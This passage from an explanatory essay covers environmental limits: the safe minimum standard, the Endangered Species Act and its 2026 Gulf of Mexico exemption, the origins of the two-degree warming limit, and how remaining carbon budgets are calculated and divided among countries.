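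The safe minimum standard differs from cost-benefit analysis with the burden of proof moved, though the two can look alike. John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, of Resources for the Future, had already advised analysts to give preservation the benefit of the doubt because they can't measure all of its benefits. These include the value many people place on the mere existence of blue whales, for example, and the value of keeping a choice open until scientists know more. Bishop estimated that protecting the condor meant giving up at most about $3 million a year, mostly in oil. Suppose the measurable benefits of protection, such as recreation, came to $2 million a year. A cost-benefit analyst who followed Krutilla and Fisher would approve drilling only if the unmeasured benefits were probably worth less than the remaining $1 million. Someone who applied the safe minimum standard would ask whether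 Americans could reasonably bear a sacrifice of $1 million a year. Bishop noted that even $3 million was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

The two questions often have the same answer, as Bishop noted, but not always. If the analyst were confident that the unmeasured benefits of protecting the condor came to only $200,000, the cost-benefit test would favour drilling. The standard would still protect the condor, because the sacrifice is trivial for a country of that size. Suppose instead that the gap were $50 billion a year and the unmeasured benefits plausibly $60 billion. The cost-benefit test would then favour protection, but many governments would call the cost unacceptable. The standard therefore depends on what people can afford as well as on who bears the burden of proof.

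Testing affordability one species at a time is awkward because almost any single cost looks small next to a national economy. Bishop reported an estimate that some 2,000 American plants faced extinction, and at $3 million each, protecting them all would have cost $6 billion a year. He replied that the condor was unusually expensive because it nested over oil, and that most species would need far less. He is probably right, but officials who judge each species separately would have no occasion to notice if he were wrong. A cap on total spending would deal with this, but it would also force them to decide which species to give up.

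People also disagree about whose costs matter. Ulrich Hampicke, a German economist whom Seidl and Tisdell discuss, asked for whom the cost is unacceptable. If a country protects a forest by keeping poor farmers out of it, the farmers may lose their livelihoods even though the cost to the country as a whole is small. Hampicke argued that in many such cases a fairer distribution of wealth would make the cost bearable, and that the real conflict is between rich and poor people alive today. Bishop's clause allows for this argument, but an official who looks only at national totals will miss it.

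Some economists doubt that the losses from extinction are large enough to need a special rule. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated that one more species is worth about $33,000 to drug research, and that losing a quarter of all species would cost drug research $111 billion in present value, about 0.01% of gross world product. Bishop and Scott reply that these estimates cover only medicines and leave out crops, energy and the role of living things in keeping soil and water usable. The estimates also assume that one drug can easily replace another. In a later paper, Craft and Simpson tried a model without that assumption and concluded that the value of a species depends on the model. Still, the low estimate shows that advocates can't assume a huge loss from each extinction, and the case for protecting a species at $3 million a year has to rest on something other than the average value of undiscovered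 drugs.

Bishop and Scott suggest a more modest use for the standard. An economist can assume that society will protect the species, calculate the cheapest way to do it, and tell politicians what it costs. They call this a soft constraint, because politicians may still decide that the cost is too high. The shadow price in the carbon example gives similar information for a single extra tonne. Under a limit with no exception, the price rises as far as needed to meet the limit. Bishop's clause adds a point at which the limit no longer applies. Anyone who sets a ceiling on global warming, or on risk from AI, has to decide whether to include such a clause.

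Like the safe minimum standard, the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, reflects doubt about confident forecasts. It applies to every kind of environmental harm, whereas the safe minimum standard concerns renewable resources that people might permanently deplete.

### The Endangered Species Act

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 comes close to Bishop's rule. It forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or authorise projects that are likely to wipe out a listed species. Tsur and Zemel recount that in the same year a zoologist found a previously unknown fish, the snail darter, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had nearly finished the $100 million Tellico Dam there. The government listed the fish as endangered, opponents of the dam sued, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act required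 it to stop the project.

Congress responded that year by adding an escape clause. A committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, could exempt a project if its benefits would "clearly outweigh" those of preserving the species. This wording is closer to Krutilla and Fisher than to Bishop, since it compares costs with benefits but favours preservation. The committee refused to exempt Tellico, but Congress exempted the dam by law in 1979 and the Authority completed it. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the government reclassified the fish from endangered to threatened. Nobody could have known when Congress acted that the species would survive.

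The 1978 amendments also required officials to consider economic effects when they mark out the habitat a species needs. In *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (1998), Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues studied how this could work for endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers. They used general equilibrium models, which trace how a change in one part of an economy, such as less water for irrigation, affects prices, jobs and output elsewhere. Officials can use these models to estimate the cost to a whole region, but they and the courts still have to judge whether that cost is intolerable. Berrens and colleagues concluded that the Act's legal framework is consistent with the safe minimum standard.

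Governments have rarely used the exemption. The committee allowed some logging in northern spotted owl habitat in the early 1990s, and after 1992 it did not meet again until 31 March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That day it voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* describes this as the broadest exemption the committee has ever considered. One of the species at risk is the Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain, according to PBS. When Bishop was writing, roughly as many condors were left, and they too lived where companies wanted to drill.

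The Act also requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth, who holds that post under the title Secretary of War, made such a finding on 13 March. In its order, published in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the committee concluded that the usual tests therefore did not apply, and it did not weigh the whale against the oil. WorkBoat, a trade magazine, reported that the meeting took 15 minutes.

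Hegseth's reasoning resembled an argument for insurance, but it protected drilling rather than the whale. Environmental groups were challenging the official opinions that allow Gulf drilling to go ahead under the Act. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, Hegseth acknowledged that drilling did not face a shutdown at the time, but thought it necessary to remove the threat in advance. The exemption was meant to rule out a court-ordered halt, but it added to the risk to the whale, and the national security provision did not require anyone to estimate that added risk.

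According to the order, existing protective measures will continue, including steps to keep ships from hitting whales. The Harvard programme's lawyers find it unclear how anyone could enforce these measures under the Act now that the activities are exempt. Environmental groups challenged the exemption in three lawsuits, arguing among other things that the security finding was arbitrary and that the committee had skipped steps the Act requires.

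The Trump administration has also proposed four changes to the Act's regulations. According to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026), they would give officials more freedom to take economic effects into account, both in deciding if a species gets protection and in choosing the measures. Supporters of the safe minimum standard accept that cost can sometimes justify an extinction, but they want that decision to be exceptional. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, economists quoted by Bishop and Scott, would let governments relax the standard only after a "serious and searching decision process". Under the proposed rules, officials would consider costs much earlier, when they decide which species to protect.

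## Tolerable windows and the origin of the two-degree limit

A safe minimum standard usually protects a single resource, such as a herd or a river, but climate change threatens many resources at once, and the emissions that cause it come from every country and build up over centuries. In 1992 governments agreed, in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but did not define danger or set a numerical limit. A few years later, German researchers proposed a method for turning limits on climate change into limits on emissions, and applied it to a ceiling of about two degrees of warming, which others had already suggested.

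### Working backwards

Climate modellers usually forecast emissions and then calculate how much the planet would warm. In the tolerable windows approach, they start with the amount of warming instead. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues describe a four-step procedure for this in *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999).

1. Governments and their advisers list the outcomes they refuse to accept, such as warming above some temperature or food production below some amount per person. Each of these limits is a guardrail.
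2. Modellers work out which future climates respect all the guardrails. Those climates make up the tolerable window.
3. The modellers calculate every path of emissions that keeps the climate inside the window, and discard any path that breaks a limit on what society can bear, such as a maximum speed for cuts.
4. Governments choose among the paths that remain, for instance by picking the cheapest.

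Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, because the modeller knows the effect and looks for causes that could produce it. Usually many emissions paths qualify, since small cuts now and steep cuts later can lead to the same temperature as steady cuts throughout. A government that picks the cheapest of these paths is doing cost-effectiveness analysis with several limits instead of one.

Petschel-Held and colleagues objected to cost-benefit analysis on practical grounds. Finding the best path requires a single scale for weighing lives, species, incomes and the interests of people not yet born, and they thought it unrealistic to expect negotiators to agree on one. Governments had already restricted ozone-destroying chemicals and sulphur dioxide by settling on acceptable levels, without comparing costs and damage in detail.

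A strict limit is hard to defend in ordinary economic terms, though. If damage rises smoothly with temperature, 2.01 degrees of warming is only slightly worse than 2 degrees, and a large enough saving would justify it. Petschel-Held and colleagues accepted that a hard limit fits the usual economic model only if damage climbs extremely fast just beyond it. They instead related their approach to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people search only until they find an option that is good enough.

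### When no path is left

Guardrails can conflict. Suppose the world emits 40 units of CO2 a year, the temperature limit allows 1,500 more units, and governments think that cutting emissions faster than 2% a year would do too much economic harm. Even if emissions start falling by 2% a year immediately and never stop falling, they will add up to 2,000 units, so no path respects both limits. If governments accepted cuts of 4% a year, the total could be as low as 1,000 units, and they could choose among several paths.

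Petschel-Held and colleagues used a simple climate model to look for emissions paths that stayed under a fixed temperature ceiling, with emissions changing by at most 2% a year. They found many such paths when warming could reach 0.2 degrees a decade, but none when the limit was 0.1 degrees. The planet was already warming by about 0.07 degrees a decade, and CO2 would have kept building up for years after emissions began to fall, pushing the rate above 0.1 degrees.

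The calculation cannot show which limit to relax. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, set out the options in *Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches* (2001). Governments can accept more climate change, perhaps after paying to help the most exposed regions adapt. They can also spend more on cutting emissions, or make the cuts cheaper through more flexible rules. This choice serves the same purpose as the "unacceptably large" clause in Bishop's safe minimum standard, except that negotiators have to name the limit they are relaxing.

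The choice of limit also matters when the guardrail is a probability. The IPCC's *Guardrail analysis* (2007) describes research on the risk that warming commits a major ocean circulation system to a shutdown. Around 2035, a high emissions path would leave the range consistent with a 5% risk, and around 2065 it would leave the range consistent with a 10% risk. Under the researchers' assumptions, even very stringent cuts could no longer hold the risk to 2%.

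Delay has a similar effect. In their main example, Petschel-Held and colleagues found that the world could continue as usual for at most about 15 years, and would then have to cut emissions by 2% a year for a very long time. If it started at once, it could take up to 30 years to change course. Charts of the permitted range can give a false impression of freedom, because a country that follows the top edge for the first few decades must then cut emissions at the maximum rate for many decades.

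### How the German advisers derived their limits

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) is a panel of natural and social scientists that advises the German government. It first used the method in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a short statement for the Convention's first conference, in Berlin. The council's English summary, *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995), describes the analysis as a "Gedankenexperiment", or thought experiment.

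The Council started from two principles, the preservation of Creation and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. For the first, it looked at the recent geological past, when the climate swung between ice ages and warm periods. Today's ecosystems took shape within that temperature range, and the Council expected them to change drastically if the planet left it. The coldest global average was 10.4 °C, in the last ice age, and the warmest was 16.1 °C, in the warm period before it. The Council widened this range by half a degree at each end.

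| Step | Global average temperature |
|---|---|
| Peak of the last warm period between ice ages | 16.1 °C |
| Ceiling after adding a margin of 0.5 °C | 16.6 °C |
| Temperature in 1995 | 15.3 °C |
| Warming still allowed in 1995 | 1.3 °C |
| Pre-industrial temperature | 14.6 °C |
| Warming that had already happened | 0.7 °C |
| Total warming allowed since pre-industrial times | 2.0 °C |

The half-degree margin loosened the limit by putting WBGU's ceiling above the warmest temperature in its record. Ciriacy-Wantrup, by contrast, had responded to uncertainty about where a herd would collapse by setting his standard at the cautious end of the range. WBGU chose generous limits so that the emission cuts it calculated would be the minimum anyone could call for.

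The principle about costs led to a limit on the speed of warming. The Council assumed that the world could bear climate damage and adaptation costs of up to 5% of its annual output, and noted that West Germany was transferring about 5% of national output to the East each year after reunification. Most studies put the damage from a doubling of CO2 at only 1% to 2% of output, which the Council associated with warming of about 0.2 degrees a decade. Those studies left out droughts, floods, storms and interactions with other environmental problems, so the Council judged that warming at that speed could cost 5%. It also assumed that adaptation gets harder near the temperature ceiling. It therefore set the limit at 0.2 degrees a decade until the planet came within one degree of the ceiling, 0.1 when a quarter of a degree was left, and zero at the ceiling. The Council called its damage assumptions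 an "Educated Guess".

The limit on the rate of warming was generous too. A German parliamentary commission had concluded that even healthy vegetation could only just keep up with warming of 0.1 degrees a decade. Petschel-Held and colleagues found no permitted path at that rate, so a government that accepted the commission's view would have had to cut emissions by more than 2% a year or let warming exceed 0.1 degrees a decade.

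The 5% figure covered the costs of climate change but not the cost of cutting emissions. WBGU's *Ziele für den Klimaschutz 1997* (1997) estimated that industrial countries could cut emissions by about 2% a year without serious economic side effects, and by as much as 4% at times if they could pay for some of the cuts abroad. It also expressed the temperature ceiling as 2 degrees above the pre-industrial level. It acknowledged that scientists generally cannot identify a level of warming below which no damage occurs, and that the choice of limit therefore belonged to a democratic process with scientific advice.

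Six years later the Council looked for support for the limit in the likely effects of warming on ecosystems, food, water and health. Graßl, Kokott and colleagues (2003) reported in *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century* that scientists could not yet derive the limit strictly from those effects, but they judged that the threshold for ecosystems and food lay around 2 degrees. They put past warming at 0.6 degrees and the remaining allowance at 1.4, which changed both figures from 1995 but kept the total at 2.

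The Council set its window without considering the cost of staying inside it. In *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach*, Yohe (1997) estimated this cost at about $17.4 trillion in present value through 2100, under a middling emissions forecast. Raising the ceiling by one degree reduced it to about $2.25 trillion. Across five forecasts, the cost of the Council's window ranged from $1.2 trillion to $300 trillion, depending on how much the world would have emitted without the limit.

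### From a rule of thumb to a treaty

William Nordhaus made the same geological argument twenty years before the Council did. DeSmog (2022) quotes a 1975 paper in which he observed that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He measured from 1970s temperatures, so his limit was somewhat looser than 2 or 3 degrees above the pre-industrial level.

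In *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), published by the Stockholm Environment Institute, an international advisory group proposed two limits on warming, 1 degree and 2 degrees above pre-industrial temperatures. According to Climatica's *1.5 and 2°C*, the scientists regarded 2 degrees as an upper limit beyond which they expected the risk of "grave damage to ecosystems" to rise rapidly. Frank Rijsberman, who led the project, recalls that they already thought unavoidable emissions would probably take the world past 1 degree, which may help explain why the 2-degree limit lasted.

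Writers still disagree about where the limit came from. The Conversation's *Why is climate change's 2 degrees Celsius of warming limit so important* traces it to Nordhaus, while the Stockholm institute calls its own report the key source. Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, traces it to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, conclude that the limit has no clear origin and that neither compelling evidence nor an informed choice by negotiators explains its adoption.

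European Union environment ministers adopted the two-degree limit in 1996. It entered the UN negotiations much later, and succeeded there partly because governments could not agree on the other goals under discussion. Before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, they had considered a linked set of goals that included a level for greenhouse gas concentrations. The only one they agreed on was 2 degrees, which Cointe and colleagues describe as the most readable option but also the vaguest and the least directly binding. The Copenhagen Accord justified it by "recognising the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 degrees. Scientists had never clearly made that recommendation as a body, and the IPCC had cited the figure as a European Union proposal.

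Governments confirmed the limit at Cancún in 2010. By 2015 more than a hundred countries wanted a stricter limit of 1.5 degrees. That year a UN review of expert opinion concluded that the guardrail idea, in which warming of up to 2 degrees counts as safe, was "inadequate". It said governments should treat 2 degrees as a line to defend while aiming for less warming. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming to "well below" 2 degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5.

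### The limits in court, and at 1.5 degrees

Under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own pledge, and no rule divides the necessary cuts among them. But courts have used the temperature limits to judge national policies. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure came from the IPCC's estimates of what rich countries would have to do to keep warming to about 2 degrees. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on the Paris limits when it ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional for lacking an adequate plan for cuts after 2030. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded that 1.5 degrees had become the main temperature goal under the Agreement, and that countries have limited discretion over what they pledge.

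The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55 degrees warmer than the late nineteenth century, making it the first calendar year above 1.5. The Paris Agreement's 1.5-degree goal refers to an average over decades, so a single year does not breach it, but in 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected that average to pass 1.5 within about ten years. The United States left the agreement in January 2026. The remaining members have kept the goal, and governments increasingly discuss "overshoot", which means passing 1.5 degrees and returning later by removing CO2 from the air.

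Governments had left room for this reading. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues pointed out that nobody had settled whether a temperature limit was a line the world must never cross or a long-term goal it could temporarily exceed. They already thought the world was unlikely to meet a 1.5-degree limit without first exceeding it. But a return to 1.5 degrees would not bring back extinct species, and the Greenland ice sheet, once gone, might regrow only in a climate colder than today's. A limit that allows overshoot loses much of its value as a guardrail against such losses, which depend on the peak temperature and how long it lasts.

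### Is the number arbitrary?

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, argues that governments kept the two-degree target after its scientific basis no longer held. The Council took its estimates of ancient temperatures from a 1987 study. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the last warm period was between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees warmer than pre-industrial times. Pielke takes the bottom of that range, adds the Council's half-degree margin and concludes that the target should have been 1 degree.

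That is only one possible answer, because the same calculation gives 1.5 degrees from the middle of the IPCC's range and 2 degrees from the top, where the Council's own estimate lay. The newer evidence is a reason to prefer a lower limit, but it does not show that, under the Council's reasoning, 2 degrees was a mistake. The margin is harder to defend because the Council offered no calculation for it, even though it makes up a quarter of the 2-degree limit.

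Knutti and colleagues make the broader criticism that no scientific assessment has ever justified 2 degrees as safe, and that there is little evidence of a single temperature at which the whole planet becomes dangerous. They also doubt how much the geological past can show about people today, who have far better technology than their ancestors but must feed more than seven billion. That doubt weakens the apparent agreement between Nordhaus and the Council, since both relied on the same comparison with the past.

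Yet Knutti and colleagues do not want to abandon temperature targets. They regard any such target as a compromise between risks, costs and moral views, much like a single speed limit for all roads. Scientists can still describe what each choice involves. In their account, the number of very hot days rises about sixfold in a world 1 degree warmer and more than twentyfold at 2 degrees. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply as the target gets lower. Such evidence gives governments good reasons to reject a limit of 5 degrees, but much weaker reasons to choose 2 over 1.8 or 2.2.

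When several numbers are about equally defensible, there is some value in everyone using the same one. Economists call such a number a focal point, a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. Two degrees gave ministers, modellers and judges a common reference, and the failure to agree on anything more exact at Copenhagen suggests that this was worth having. Reconsidering the number whenever estimates of ancient temperatures change would lose some of that benefit.

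The benefit has been smaller than the speed-limit comparison implies. Police can stop any driver who breaks a speed limit, but no country can obey or break a global temperature limit by itself, and without an agreed division of the remaining emissions each can blame the others. Knutti and colleagues found the target useful for anchoring discussion but ineffective at producing the required emissions cuts. They also thought the debate over whether the limit should be 1.5 or 2 degrees mattered little for immediate decisions, because both limits called for much the same first steps.

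Pielke would replace the temperature target with the goal of ending the use of fossil fuels, which has the advantage that countries and companies could measure their own progress towards it. In *Climate Protection as a World Citizen Movement* (2014), the German Council (WBGU) set a similar goal of zero CO2 emissions from fossil fuels by 2070 at the latest, but it kept the two-degree guardrail. A goal of zero still needs a date, and without a temperature limit or an estimate of damage, there would be no climate reason to prefer 2070 to 2100.

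## Cumulative carbon budgets

A temperature limit implies a total amount of CO2 that the world can still emit, which gives governments a reason to end emissions by a particular date. Two studies published in *Nature* in April 2009 made this link. According to *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), they found that the risk of dangerous warming depends mainly on total CO2 emissions over time, and much less on the short-term rate of emissions. Emitting more slowly therefore delays dangerous warming but doesn't prevent it unless emissions eventually stop.

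In *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, Myles Allen and colleagues ran simple climate models over a wide range of emissions paths. For a given total of emissions, peak warming hardly changed with their timing or highest yearly rate. A total of one trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of CO2, most likely led to a peak of 2°C of warming from CO2, and humanity had already emitted about half of it. Allen and colleagues recommended limiting total emissions because scientists could estimate the resulting warming more reliably than the warming from a fixed concentration of greenhouse gases.

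### Why warming follows the total

The warming per tonne of CO2 emitted stays about the same as CO2 builds up, because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already there absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths where the gas is most effective. The concentration is now 54% above its pre-industrial level, so an extra part per million traps about a third less heat than it would have in 1750. But the ocean and the land take up a smaller share of each tonne as the total grows, partly because seawater that has absorbed CO2 is chemically less able to absorb more, so a larger share stays in the air.

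The timing of emissions matters little for a similar reason. After emissions stop, the ocean keeps absorbing CO2, which tends to cool the planet. The deep ocean also keeps warming and so draws less heat from the surface, which tends to warm the planet. Both processes depend on how quickly surface water mixes with deep water, so they run at similar speeds. In most models the temperature stays roughly level for decades after emissions reach zero.

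Methane breaks down in about twelve years, so steady methane emissions hold warming roughly constant, while steady CO2 emissions keep increasing it. A carbon budget therefore covers only CO2, and scientists account for the other gases separately.

Scientists call the warming per tonne the transient climate response to cumulative emissions. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. At the central estimate, a trillion tonnes of carbon would cause about 1.65 degrees of warming, somewhat less than Allen and colleagues estimated.

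### Calculating what is left

The remaining budget comes from a short formula.

Remaining budget = (warming limit − warming so far − warming still to come from other gases − delayed warming from past CO2) ÷ warming per tonne − allowance for Earth-system feedbacks

The feedbacks are processes such as thawing permafrost, which releases more CO2 and methane as the planet warms. The table shows the calculation for 1.5 degrees with the inputs from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026), a yearly update of the IPCC's main figures.

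| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Warming limit | 1.50 °C |
| Average human-caused warming, 2016–2025 | −1.24 °C |
| Further warming expected from other gases | −0.10 °C |
| Delayed warming from past CO2 (central estimate) | 0 °C |
| Warming left for CO2 | 0.16 °C |
| Divided by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes | 356 billion tonnes |
| Emitted since the middle of 2016–2025 | −213 billion tonnes |
| Earth-system feedbacks | −7 billion tonnes |
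| Remaining from the start of 2026 | 136 billion tonnes |

Forster and colleagues publish a figure of 130 billion tonnes, and rounding probably explains the difference. The line for other gases includes sulphur pollution, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. As countries clean up their air, they lose that cooling, so less of the allowed warming is left for CO2.

If warming is 0.45 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, each extra tenth of a degree would add about 220 billion tonnes to the carbon budget. In the published table it adds only about 185 billion, presumably because other gases cause part of the extra warming.

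The other main source of budgets is the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that tallies the world's CO2 emissions every year. The table compares its last two budget estimates for 1.5 degrees with those in the last two *Indicators* updates.

| Estimate for 1.5 °C | Billion tonnes left | Years at current emissions |
|---|---|---|
| *Indicators*, 2025 update, from the start of 2025 | 130 | 3 |
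| Global Carbon Project, 2025 edition, from the start of 2026 | 170 | 4 |
| *Indicators*, 2026 update, from the start of 2026 | 130 | 3 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2026 edition | 150 | 3½ |

The first figure comes from the University of Leeds' *Scientists find three years left of remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C*, and the last from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which also projects record emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. For 2 degrees, the Global Carbon Project estimates a remaining budget of 1,055 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, and Forster and colleagues estimate 1,050 billion. Either budget equals about 25 years of current emissions.

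These totals can be used to compare 2070 and 2100 as dates for ending emissions. If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes in 2026 to zero in 2070, they would total about 920 billion tonnes, which gives a better than even chance of staying below 2 degrees. If they fell in a straight line to zero in 2100 instead, they would total about 1,550 billion tonnes, and the chance would be roughly one in four.

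### The choice of probability

All the budgets above give an even chance of meeting the limit. A better chance requires a smaller budget, as these figures from Forster and colleagues show. They are in billions of tonnes, counted from the start of 2026.

| Limit | 17% chance | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7 °C | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 |
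| 1.8 °C | 1,220 | 870 | 680 | 550 | 430 |
| 1.9 °C | 1,510 | 1,090 | 860 | 700 | 560 |
| 2 °C | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The spread comes from uncertainty about warming per tonne. If warming is 0.63 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes, the top of the IPCC's likely range, the calculation for 1.5 degrees gives 34 billion tonnes instead of 136 billion. This is close to the published budget for an 83% chance, which would last less than nine months at current emissions. Raising the chance of staying within the limit from 50% to 83% removes three quarters of the budget for 1.5 degrees but only a third of the budget for 2 degrees.

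A budget of about 680 billion tonnes gives an even chance of staying below 1.8 degrees, about a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.9 and an 83% chance of staying below 2. The same policy could accurately be described in any of these ways. A 2-degree target implies a specific limit on emissions only when it is paired with a probability, and the Paris Agreement does not specify one.

The percentages also leave out uncertainty about emissions other than carbon dioxide. The budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about four fifths. Depending on the actual cuts, any of the budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the entire budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

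### Why the estimates move

In 2021 the IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of the fall. About 100 billion more comes from better models of sulphur and similar pollution, which give more weight to the cooling that will be lost as this pollution declines. Most of the rest comes from recent warming that was faster than expected.

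Revisions can also raise the estimated budget. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes between the 2025 and 2026 updates, yet the budget for 1.5 degrees stayed at 130 billion because the previous estimate had been too low. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) attributes the revision to a smaller rise in estimated human-caused warming than scientists had expected.

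Small budgets are especially sensitive to such changes. Revising past warming by a hundredth of a degree moves the budget by 22 billion tonnes, or about half a year of emissions. The two sources' estimates for the start of 2026 differ by 40 billion tonnes, which is equivalent to less than two hundredths of a degree, too small a difference for thermometer records to resolve. The same revision changes the budget for 2 degrees by only about 4%.

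### Dividing the budget

Countries make climate policy, so a world total has little force until each country knows its share. Britain's legal "carbon budgets" are five-year caps on national emissions, but Parliament did not set them by applying an agreed rule for dividing a world total. The table divides the 1,050 billion tonnes for 2 degrees in three ways, using rounded figures for population and fossil emissions.

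| Rule | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to current emissions | 140 | 340 | 90 |
| Equally per person | 40 | 180 | 190 |
| Equally per person, counting emissions since 1850 | −320 | 210 | 450 |

Sharing the carbon budget in proportion to current emissions, which economists call grandfathering, gives each country time to replace its existing power stations and vehicles. It also rewards countries for having polluted more. Few people defend it as fair, but any plan in which all countries cut emissions by the same percentage uses it implicitly.

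Dividing the carbon budget equally per person treats the atmosphere as common property. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) proposed this in 2009. At the emissions of the time, the United States would have used up its share in about six years, Germany in ten and India in 88. Critics point out that people in cold or thinly populated countries need more energy, and that some of China's emissions come from making goods for export. Each country's share also depends on whether the rule uses today's population or that of 2050.

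Counting past emissions holds countries responsible for them, and on that basis the United States has already used far more than its share of the carbon budget. Americans can object that nobody in 1900 knew about the harm and that the emitters are dead. Indians can answer that living Americans still enjoy the wealth those emissions produced. Starting the count in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, weakens the excuse of ignorance but leaves out most of the emissions from Europe's industrialisation.

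Other proposals divide the effort by ability to pay, or let people make cuts wherever they are cheapest. The last concerns efficiency, and governments can combine it with any of the others. In the earlier example of two countries that trade permits, the initial division decided who paid whom but did not change where the cuts took place. The division therefore transfers wealth between countries, which helps explain why they have not agreed on one.

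Courts have sometimes had to rule without an agreement. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court used a national budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, which another panel of government advisers had calculated from an equal share per person. The court found that the climate law would leave less than 1 billion tonnes of this budget after 2030. It acknowledged that the figure was uncertain, but thought the legislature still had to take it into account. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights faulted Switzerland for not quantifying its emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise.

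### What a usable budget needs

Carbon budgets work as well as they do because CO2 has five properties that many other harmful things lack.

1. The harm depends on a running total. Smoke clears when a factory closes, so a sensible limit on smoke applies to the amount per day. CO2 accumulates.
2. Every tonne counts alike. A tonne from a Polish power station warms the planet about as much as one from a Brazilian forest fire, whichever came first.
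3. People can measure the total. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) puts emissions in 2025 at 42.8 billion tonnes, give or take 3.2 billion. Fossil emissions are known to within about 5%, because companies keep records of the fuel they sell, but the estimate for deforestation and other land use could be wrong by more than half.
4. The total converts into the guardrail. Warming per tonne turns a limit in degrees into a limit in tonnes.
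5. Governments can assign shares. Most emissions have an identifiable source within some country's borders, so a government can count them and cap them.

Uncertainty about past emissions affects the carbon budget less than uncertainty about how much warming each tonne causes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that scientists have raised their estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, mainly because cement reabsorbs less CO2 than they had thought. The uncertainty in warming per tonne changes the budget for 2 degrees by hundreds of billions of tonnes. Dividing the budget into shares is more a political problem than a technical one, since anyone can calculate the shares once a rule is chosen.

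A hazard that lacks one of these properties may still need a different kind of limit, such as a cap on yearly methane emissions. The same check applies to other proposed budgets, including any for catastrophic risk from AI.

### Overshoot

The carbon budget for 1.5 degrees will probably run out around the end of this decade. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a group that assesses governments' climate policies, projects warming of 2.7 degrees in 2100 under current policies and 1.9 degrees if governments carry out all their pledges. The group wants governments to bring warming back down to about 1.2 or 1.3 degrees by 2100.

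The world would exceed the carbon budget and then remove the excess CO2 from the air. Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes. According to the Global Carbon Project, methods other than planting trees now remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which is less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. At that rate, that cooling would take about 100,000 years. New forests remove far more, about 1.9 billion tonnes a year, but permanent deforestation emits twice as much.

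Reversing an overshoot may also require removing more carbon dioxide than was emitted beyond the budget. The calculation assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting one warmed it. Forster and colleagues consider this likely for a small overshoot, but some models suggest that it holds less well for a large one.

If planners count future removals, almost any emissions path fits the budget. A country that exceeds its limit by 10 billion tonnes this decade and keeps a promise to remove them in the 2080s ends the century with the same net total as if it had stayed within the limit. But its excess emissions make the world hotter in between. Governments could avoid this by setting one budget for emissions up to the peak and a separate duty to remove CO2 afterwards. They would also have to divide that duty among countries, which no agreement has done so far.

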